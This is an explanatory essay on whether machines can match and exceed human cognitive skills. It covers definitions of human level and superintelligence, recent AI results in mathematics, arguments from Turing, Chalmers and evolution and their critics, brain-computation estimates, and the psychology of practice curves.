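# Can machines match and exceed human cognitive skills? Speed, copying and the history of human skill gains

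## What would it mean for a machine to match or exceed human cognitive skills?

The question of whether machines can match and exceed human cognitive skills is about as old as the field of artificial intelligence (AI). The British mathematician Alan Turing took up a version of it in 1950. The usual argument that machines can do both has two steps. First, an artificial system could do whatever a human mind can do. Second, it would then surpass that level, because engineers can run machines faster, copy them, enlarge them and redesign them, which nobody can do with a brain. Those who doubt the second step reply that people have also raised their own skills for thousands of years through practice, teaching and better tools, and that in many fields people with good tools may already be close to the best performance possible.

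A cognitive skill is the ability to do well at a task that consists of taking in, processing and giving out information, such as translating a contract or proving a theorem. Carrying a piano is a physical task. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems, draws the same distinction between cognitive and physical tasks. It also judges a system by what it can do, not how it does it. By that standard, a chess program that beats everybody has the skill of playing chess, whether or not it is conscious.

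Most of the machines in question are models, which are very large sets of numbers that turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers, using data or practice, and running the finished model is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Each running copy of a model is an instance, and a company can run many instances at once. An artificial agent is an AI system that chooses actions over several steps to pursue a goal. For example, it might read a bug report, find the faulty code, try a repair and run the tests.

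### Which humans?

"Human level" covers a wide range of performance because people differ enormously. The human range at a task runs from a beginner's performance to that of the best living person, and nobody is near the top of it at everything. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (AI Impacts, 2022) argues that if human level means doing each task as well as the most proficient person does it, no single brain is at human level, and only the whole population is.

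Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by percentile. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so for English essays it is with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Systems are also graded by breadth. Stockfish, a chess program, is superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were general, but in most tasks they were at the lowest level, equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for a general system that performs at least respectably.

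Other groups have chosen different people as the human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They would compare a system with the distribution of that sample's scores in each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, uses a much higher standard. At least two experienced researchers attempt each task, and the better attempt becomes the human score. The same system can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another.

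Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, consider many claims of "human level" misleading for this reason, since they depend on the benchmark and on who was available for comparison. They propose grading a task by the share *p* of the world's population that would succeed at it, with a level *L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*). If the base *B* is 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. A system can then perform well above typical people but below the best. The method's weakness is its estimate of *p*. Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from existing school and aptitude tests and have a language model extrapolate to everyone else.

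Tools complicate the comparison between machines and people. An agent is a model plus the software around it, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the two together, though they concede that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The researchers in *TasteVal* could use an AI model to write their code, but not to design experiments or interpret results. That rule is reasonable for a test of judgement, but it means the score reflects people who had some help from tools, though less than they would have at work.

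### The example of mathematical proof

Whether machines match humans at proving theorems depends greatly on which humans they are compared with. Machines have clearly, and recently, surpassed the median adult, who could not prove anything that a mathematician would publish. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, a Romanian news report of October 2026, says that less than two years earlier AI models had trouble with exercises from the GCSE, the British school exam for sixteen-year-olds. In July 2025 a model from OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

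The best individual mathematicians are harder to match. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions had never appeared online. They found that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI thought that at least six of its own attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of them, and human experts had worked alongside the models, so the models may not have solved the problems independently. By October OpenAI had released more than 700 manuscripts from an unnamed model, including a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that this result would mean "an instant Fields Medal" for a human author, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved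 One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Even before this release, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, judged that AI had gone within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

These results are provisional. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, and that only about 42 percent of the main results came with a computer-checkable proof. Proving is also only part of a mathematician's work. Twenty-eight Fields medallists warned in an open letter that using open problems as a benchmark could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

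It is unclear whether a machine can match a large group of experts. The model had produced full or partial solutions to 372 long-standing problems that the whole field had left unsolved, at an average cost equal to about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on only about nine percent, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed which ones it failed to solve. Thousands of experts had not necessarily worked together on each long-standing problem, and probably only a handful of people had given some of them serious attention. Nobody knows how a coordinated field would have done on the same list.

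The last comparison is with people who use tools, and the result depends on which tools they may use. If mathematicians may use the model itself, the model working alone can at best match them, because they can always give it the problem. At present they also add something by checking its work. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution.

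### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive fields. This definition, too, is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to establish the term, used the best human brains in practically every field as the standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998).

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that can be divided into parts. Leo and Pablo write in the wiki entry *Collective superintelligence* that, to qualify, the whole must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very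 general domains, which presumably rules out today's companies and universities. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

The guide compares this to baking, where one baker may surpass another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Speed and numbers help to different degrees with a task such as finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually bring about the other two, so in the long run all three could accomplish the same things, even if they start out good at different tasks.

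Two later definitions are stricter than a comparison with the best individual. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms what all of humanity could do with global coordination and without help from other advanced AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for something far above that. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, something like an entire specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. It must also do so in about a tenth of the time. The ASI itself may be a collective of millions of instances.

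The date is there because the level of human performance changes over time. People with better technology, textbooks and schooling can do more, so a system that beats the experts of one decade may not beat those of the next. Genewein and colleagues point out that if people could use any technology they might develop, no machine could ever surpass humanity at anything, because people could first build a superintelligence and then solve the task with it. Experts who start from 2010 technology and have ten years cannot do this. Ngo's exclusion of other advanced AI also rules this out, but it still allows all other tools to improve.

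A drawback of fixing the date at 2010 is that a system could meet the standard while adding rather little to what a research group in 2026 can already do, because that group has software its 2010 predecessors lacked. Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative that would avoid this problem, in which a system would count as ASI once it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. They decide against it, partly because it might lead readers to think people are obsolete, when people would still be needed to put such a system to uses they find worthwhile.

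### Training for the task, or generalising to it

How a machine acquires its skills also matters for the argument. Ngo distinguishes a task-based approach from a generalisation-based one. In the first, developers optimise a system for each task, as with the programs that learned Go or the video game StarCraft through vast amounts of play. In the second, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to handle new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo's example is GPT-2, an early language model that was trained to predict the next word in a body of text and then achieved record results on several other language tasks.

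People are generalisers in this sense. Neither evolution nor childhood trained anyone to run a company, but some people do it well using skills they acquired for other purposes. Ngo expects the task-based approach to handle many tasks where data are plentiful, perhaps including most of those in medicine, law and mathematics. He doubts that it will produce a good chief executive. Learning by trial and error can take billions of steps even for simpler tasks, and there are too few chief executives to learn from. Their decisions also depend on the state of the firm, its rivals and the wider world, which nobody can simulate in enough detail. A machine would have to use skills it had learned on other tasks, as people do.

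Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and then faced opponents with different styles, which could be counted as one task or two. The distinction still affects what we can conclude from a given success. A superhuman score at one task with abundant data shows that machines can exceed people at that task. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so in virtually all fields, as the definitions of superintelligence require.

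### The argument in premises

The two-step argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. For any cognitive task that people can do, a machine could do it as well as they can.
2. Machines have advantages that people lack: engineers can speed them up, copy them, enlarge them and redesign them.
3. These advantages turn into skill, so that more speed, more copies and better designs produce better performance across most fields.
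4. Machines can therefore far exceed people in most fields.

The case for the first premise begins with the brain, a physical object that already has these skills. AI Impacts see a gap in this reasoning, because something can be physically possible without anyone being able to make it. For example, no engineer could reproduce the exact configuration that the water of Niagara Falls took over the last ten minutes. AI Impacts think intelligence is different, partly because present methods already produce systems that recognise images and write in a roughly human way. Theory about what machines can compute therefore bears on the premise, as does the record of how far they have progressed through the range of human ability and how much data they needed.

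The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from engineering, and fewer people dispute it. Electronic components switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and an exact copy of a model has everything the original learned. Genewein and colleagues also cite larger working memory, faster input and output, the ability to move to new hardware, and direct sharing of experience between instances. All of these advantages grow with more computing power.

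Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. It is not obvious that a thousand copies of a mediocre chess player could match a champion. Some tasks also leave little or no room for improvement. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nobody can be much better than a sensible adult at choosing lunch from a menu. AI Impacts believe that many tasks are more like Go, where machines turned out to have plenty of room to improve on the best human players, but they acknowledge that they have seen no careful accounting of this. It would help to measure how much machines gain from longer reasoning, more instances and larger models, and how much of the remaining error in a field is avoidable. Human history would help too, since people have gained skill from more time, greater numbers and shared knowledge, and the size of those gains gives some idea of what a machine with far more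 of each might achieve. Where a machine cannot improve the quality of a result, it may still deliver it sooner or more cheaply. Speed alone does not meet Genewein and colleagues' standard, which also requires the system to do the task better.

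## Could a machine in principle do everything a human mind can do?

The premise that a machine could match people at any cognitive task concerns machines that somebody could build, whether or not anybody has. Its defenders argue from the mathematics of computers, the physical nature of the brain and the brain's evolutionary history. Each argument depends on an assumption that a critic can reasonably question.

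### Turing's universal machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether any imaginable digital computer could do well at this.

Turing's argument begins with discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. One example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it. The wheel has three positions and the lever has two, so a table with six entries describes everything the machine will do. A digital computer can store such a table and look up each next state, so with enough memory and speed it can mimic any discrete-state machine. Turing called digital computers universal for this reason. A new task needs a new program rather than a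 new kind of machine.

This result helps only if a mind is close enough to a discrete-state machine and if somebody can supply the program. Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small difference in the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse leaving it. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities. When asked for the value of π, it might give 3.13 on one occasion and 3.15 on another. A digital computer cannot predict which value the analyser will give, but to imitate it, the computer only has to choose among such values with suitable probabilities. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two apart.

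The program is the harder requirement, and Turing offered less support for it. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He hoped it would be faster to write a program that resembled a child's mind and then teach it.

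### Emulating a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a more direct route to the program, which is to copy it from a brain. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the emulation argument in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries.

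Biology and physics support the first premise. To deny it, one would have to hold that a process outside physical law helps determine what neurons do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for a form this strong. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled. The third premise is close to true by definition, because an emulation reproduces behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. They may be right, but such a system could still translate the contract or prove the theorem.

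The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that we can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as we like. That would make emulation possible in principle, but simulating a brain particle by particle would take vastly more computation than anybody expects to have. He also notes that scientists are getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, and he sees no sign of a limit. This is an extrapolation, and the more detail an emulation needs, the further beyond current abilities it has to go.

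Chalmers uses a loose standard and a strict one for emulating a brain. The argument itself only requires an emulation to simulate the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The strict standard, described in *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), is a perfect copy, in which each neuron has a computational element that gives exactly the same output as the neuron would for every input. The same must hold for any other components, inside or outside neurons, that affect what the brain does. The copy does not need the brain's chemistry, provided the inputs and outputs match. If any relevant component does something that no computer can calculate, a perfect copy on a computer is impossible.

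The loose standard is enough for cognitive skill. A translator would word the same passage differently on Monday and Friday, yet be equally skilled on both days. An emulation could likewise diverge from the original brain within seconds and still translate equally well. But it must include everything the skill depends on. For example, an emulation that reproduced the firing of neurons but omitted the slow changes in their connections might hold a sensible conversation and remember none of it the next day. Neuroscientists do not yet know which details an engineer could safely omit, and this is the largest gap in the argument.

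Even a successful emulation would have only one person's skills. If "everything a human mind can do" means matching the best person at each task, engineers would need to emulate many people or teach the emulations new skills. Chalmers also notes that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains more accurately does not make the emulations more intelligent. The argument therefore supports the claim that machines can match people, but it is little help in judging whether machines can surpass them.

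### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan and can aim for intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to the history of flight, in which birds, bats and insects showed that flying was possible long before people managed it.

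Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence. The argument depends on inferring from this that engineers can produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two versions of this inference. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so clever people will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers could rerun the evolutionary process itself on fast computers.

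Both readings assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, and our existence is weak evidence for this. Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet, whether it evolves on most planets with life or needs so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

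How much this selection effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how observers should reason from their own existence. Under one rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Intelligence would then probably be easy to evolve, since that would put observers on more planets. Some people object to reaching this conclusion with almost no biological evidence. Under the main rival, the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. We then have to look for clues in the evolutionary record, such as abilities that evolved separately in several lineages. Selection effects cannot easily explain those, because our own existence required only one lineage to succeed. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence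 might have been extremely hard to evolve, but not extreme difficulty altogether. They think the argument should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

The plan to rerun evolution would also take a huge amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate, erring on the high side, that the world's animals have about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons at any one time. They calculate that simulating a billion years of those neurons in a single year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. FLOPS are floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. (The inputs they list seem to give a low end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>, which would make the task harder still.) The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS. A data centre with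 half a million current AI chips would reach about 10<sup>21</sup>.

Growth in hardware will not close that gap. Genewein and colleagues report that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on computation about 2.5-fold. At those rates, going from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOPS would take about seventeen years, and by then annual spending would have to be several million times today's level. Repeating evolution's work would therefore require a far more efficient method.

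There is reason to think that an engineer could evolve intelligence with less computation than it would take to replicate natural selection. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer can avoid this waste and can also provide a series of tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom cannot say how much computation this would save. It might be a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>, and simulating evolution is feasible only if the saving is towards the upper end.

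Turing had made a similar comparison, in which the design of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be quicker than evolution because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Modern training applies the same principle automatically. An algorithm calculates how each of a model's numbers contributed to an error and adjusts them all to reduce it, whereas evolution relied on random mutations that happened to help.

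Human intelligence may have needed some special feature of our ancestors' lives. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, for example, has linked it to the demands of living in large social groups. Richard Ngo thinks engineers could recreate most such features in training, for instance by having many artificial agents compete and cooperate. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature, and suggest that one built to reward abstract reasoning would work better. This depends on engineers being able to find out which features were important and having the resources to reproduce them. If intelligence depended on a long and peculiar sequence of environments, nobody would know which sequence to build.

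### Gödel, bodies and complex systems

Some critics argue that no computer could do everything a brain does. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system powerful enough to express arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes people more sophisticated than any machine. In his argument, a machine that derives theorems by fixed rules is a formal system of this kind, so a mathematician who studies the machine can find a statement that it will never prove and can see that the statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar view.

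The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows that the machine's rules are consistent, and nobody is in a position to know that for a system as complicated as a human brain. Turing answered a version of the objection in 1950. He granted that every digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them, but pointed out that people often give wrong answers too and that nobody has proved they are free of such limits. A person who finds a question that one machine can't answer has beaten only that machine, and another machine may be able to answer it. It is also hard to name an ordinary cognitive task that depends on the statements Gödel had in mind, and AI systems already prove theorems that mathematicians care about.

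Penrose also claims that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes, since nothing in his argument requires an AI to be an ordinary computer. This reply supports the view that some artificial system could match a brain, but it leaves open whether the computers that run every current AI model could do so. Ngo's answer covers those computers too, because he thinks conditions inside the brain are too messy for its intelligence to depend on delicate quantum effects.

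Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, objected in 1972 that human skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced driver at a junction responds to the whole situation rather than consulting a list of instructions. She draws on her body and a lifetime of living among other people, and no programmer could write all of that down. Turing had anticipated part of this objection too. He accepted that rules of conduct could not tell a person what to do in every circumstance, even at traffic lights. But he distinguished these rules, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body responds. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour. Chalmers makes the same point about artificial neural networks, which follow no explicit rules for the task and therefore avoid much of Dreyfus's criticism.

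Dreyfus's argument about the body is harder to dismiss. If some understanding comes only from moving about in the world, a system trained only on text may lack it. This is an objection to one way of training a machine, since engineers can also give a system cameras, a robot body or a simulated world. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from infancy, as evidence that education can succeed without all the usual senses as long as teacher and pupil can communicate. But she had a body and a sense of touch, so her case does not show that a mind can learn with neither.

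Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object on different grounds in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They regard the human mind and body as a complex system, like the weather or an ecosystem. Such systems change their make-up over time and behave differently in each new context, so data about their past do not reliably represent their future. They conclude that no mathematical model can adequately capture such a system, and that computers, which can run only mathematical models, therefore cannot have human-level general intelligence.

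Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will ever predict what a given person will say next March, but a machine can have a person's skills without predicting that person. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling their brains. The point about changing contexts is stronger, since a system that has learned from the past may fail when the world changes. But people also have only the past to learn from, and they cope with change reasonably well. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to fail at conversation because contexts change, yet language models now converse at length on almost any subject.

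### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists led by Iris van Rooij made a much more precise objection. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they claimed to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. They infer that any AI systems built in the near future are at best decoys.

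They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions in which to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Her data consist of pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is what a person did in it. A probability distribution D determines how often each pair turns up, and she can draw as many samples from it as she has time for. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

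Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those suitable in situation *s*. The fraction |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| is therefore the success rate of picking a behaviour at random. The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which the program must beat this rate, where *n* is the size of the problem. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than some rate of this form. The standard is deliberately low, so that if even this is intractable, real engineers would seem to have no hope.

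The proof works by reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is already known to be hard. Perfect-vs-Chance provides samples of strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, she could decide by running it on these samples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Because Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such method can exist.

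Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, thinks the proof goes wrong where the engineer applies her method to these samples. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he observes that D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the formal proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on arbitrary strings of zeros and ones, so the engineer may have such a method and still be unable to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

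Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess almost always make legal moves, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences. Natural images have a regular structure too. If the theorem covers every distribution that a computer can sample, the proof can work, but it then shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. A standard example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output.

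Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so a reader could replace "human-like cognition" with "recognising the images in ImageNet" without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to recognise those images is intractable, although programs learned to do it in 2012. The same proof would apply to telling dark images from bright ones, which is trivial. He compares the error to saying that a particular logic puzzle must be hard because some puzzles of its type are.

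A defender might answer that people face such an open-ended range of situations that their behaviour is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that a proof of this would be very interesting, but that the paper does not contain one. A defender might also argue that if people can carry out any algorithm, their behaviour includes some functions that nobody can learn from examples. But people can hold only a few things in mind, so they do long calculations on paper, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has a much easier task. Many of the algorithms people use also exist as computer code, which could be part of the training data.

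Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others before it has seen any data. No method is best at every problem, but a method whose bias suits a particular problem can learn it efficiently. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a structure suited to natural images. Nobody has proved whether there is a bias that suits human behaviour equally well. According to a Dutch report of a talk by van Rooij, in Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem is that learning a model of human cognition from examples is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design.

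Guerzhoy shows that the proof fails as it stands, but he acknowledges that he has not shown human behaviour to be learnable. The theorem also covers only systems that learn from examples of what people do, so it does not apply to an emulation, which copies the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

### Does the hardware suffice?

Turing did not expect hardware to prevent a computer from matching a brain. Estimates of the brain's storage in his day ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, and he favoured the lower end. He also noted that electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

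Later estimates depend mainly on how much detail of each neuron matters. Shulman and Bostrom give the computation needed to simulate one neuron at several levels of detail. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons in a human brain, a little under 10<sup>11</sup>, gives the totals in the table, which compares them with Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that performs a little over 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision.

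| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a brain | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that treat groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> | under a thousandth of one |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> | about a twentieth of one |
| Electrically realistic neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10<sup>17</sup> | about 50 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> | about 50,000 to 500,000 |

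The most thorough study of the question is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of its four methods counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs one to a hundred operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second (FLOPS) for the whole brain.

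Another method starts with a part of the nervous system whose work machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith also derived an upper limit from physics. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most around 10<sup>22</sup> bits a second. His remaining method used the rate at which information moves around the brain as a clue to how much computation it does.

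Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10 percent. One B200 chip exceeds the lower figure, while the higher one would take nearly half a million of them. The largest AI companies could reach either figure, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to be what prevents machines from matching people. The uncertainty matters much more for cost, because an AI worker would be affordable if it ran on one chip but not if it needed a whole data centre.

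A computer needs memory as well as arithmetic. A B200 has a little under 200 gigabytes of fast memory, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. That is in the middle of the range Turing quoted, but far too little to store one bit per synapse. A simulation that tracked every synapse would need many chips and would spend much of its time moving data between them.

Carlsmith's condition about software acknowledges that even ample hardware is useless without the right program. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a program to the 2012 standard on ImageNet has since fallen about threefold each year. Over ten years, that rate would reduce it by a factor of nearly 60,000. The same chip can therefore produce a poor image recogniser or an excellent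 one, depending on what engineers have learned.

An engineer with enough chips to run a mind would also have to find the program, and that search may take far more computation than running the program. Carlsmith's figure covers a brain that already has its skills. A person acquires those skills through years of learning, with a brain that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape.

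## How far can practice raise one person's skills?

People get better at nearly every task they practise, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists have tried for about a century to describe this slowdown and to find out whether it ends in a limit. Their results give some idea of how much skill a mind can gain just from having more time.

### The power law of practice

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that one formula describes how practice speeds people up at a wide range of tasks:

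*T*(*N*) = *T*(1) × *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Under the power law of practice, the time a person takes on trial number *N* is *T*(*N*) = *T*(1) × *N*⁻ᵇ, where *T*(1) is the time on the first trial and *b* sets how steeply the time falls. If *b* is 0.3, each doubling of practice cuts the time to about 81 percent of its previous value. Someone who needs 100 seconds for the first trial will need 81 for the second, 66 for the fourth and about 13 for the thousandth. Getting from 13 seconds to 10 takes another thousand trials. At this rate, halving the time always requires about ten times as many total trials.

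The formula usually accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in people's times in the published data. Newell and Rosenbloom explained the slowdown by the patterns that people learn, which they called chunks. Larger patterns save more time but come up far less often. In one of their examples, one or more of ten lights come on and the person presses the matching buttons. The two leftmost lights are on together in about a quarter of the trials, so people soon learn to respond to that pair as a unit. Each of the 1,023 possible combinations of all ten lights comes up only about once in a thousand trials.

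Many of the curves behind the power law were averages over several people, and an average can have a different shape from every curve that went into it. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort looked at individual learners and found that an exponential curve usually fitted them better:

*T*(*N*) = *A* + *B* × e<sup>−*cN*</sup>

*A* is the fastest time the person will ever reach, *B* is the time that practice can save, and *c* is the rate of learning. On this curve, every trial removes the same fraction of the gap between the person's current time and *A*.

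Suppose two people start 10 seconds above their fastest times. One halves the gap every 10 trials and the other every 100. Their average gap falls by 28 percent in the first 10 trials, mostly because of the quick learner. It falls by only 7 percent between trials 100 and 110, because the quick learner has almost nothing left to gain. The average gap therefore shrinks more and more slowly, much as it would under a power law, although neither person's rate of learning has changed.

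*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) also attributes the power law to averaging, but finds that a simple exponential curve doesn't quite fit either. In a clear majority of the types of experiment it covers, the best fit is a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly before the large gains begin. One likely reason is that people need time to find a good way of doing the task. Anderson (1999) mentions a related argument by the psychologist Timothy Rickard that the power law is at best approximate when people change strategy during practice.

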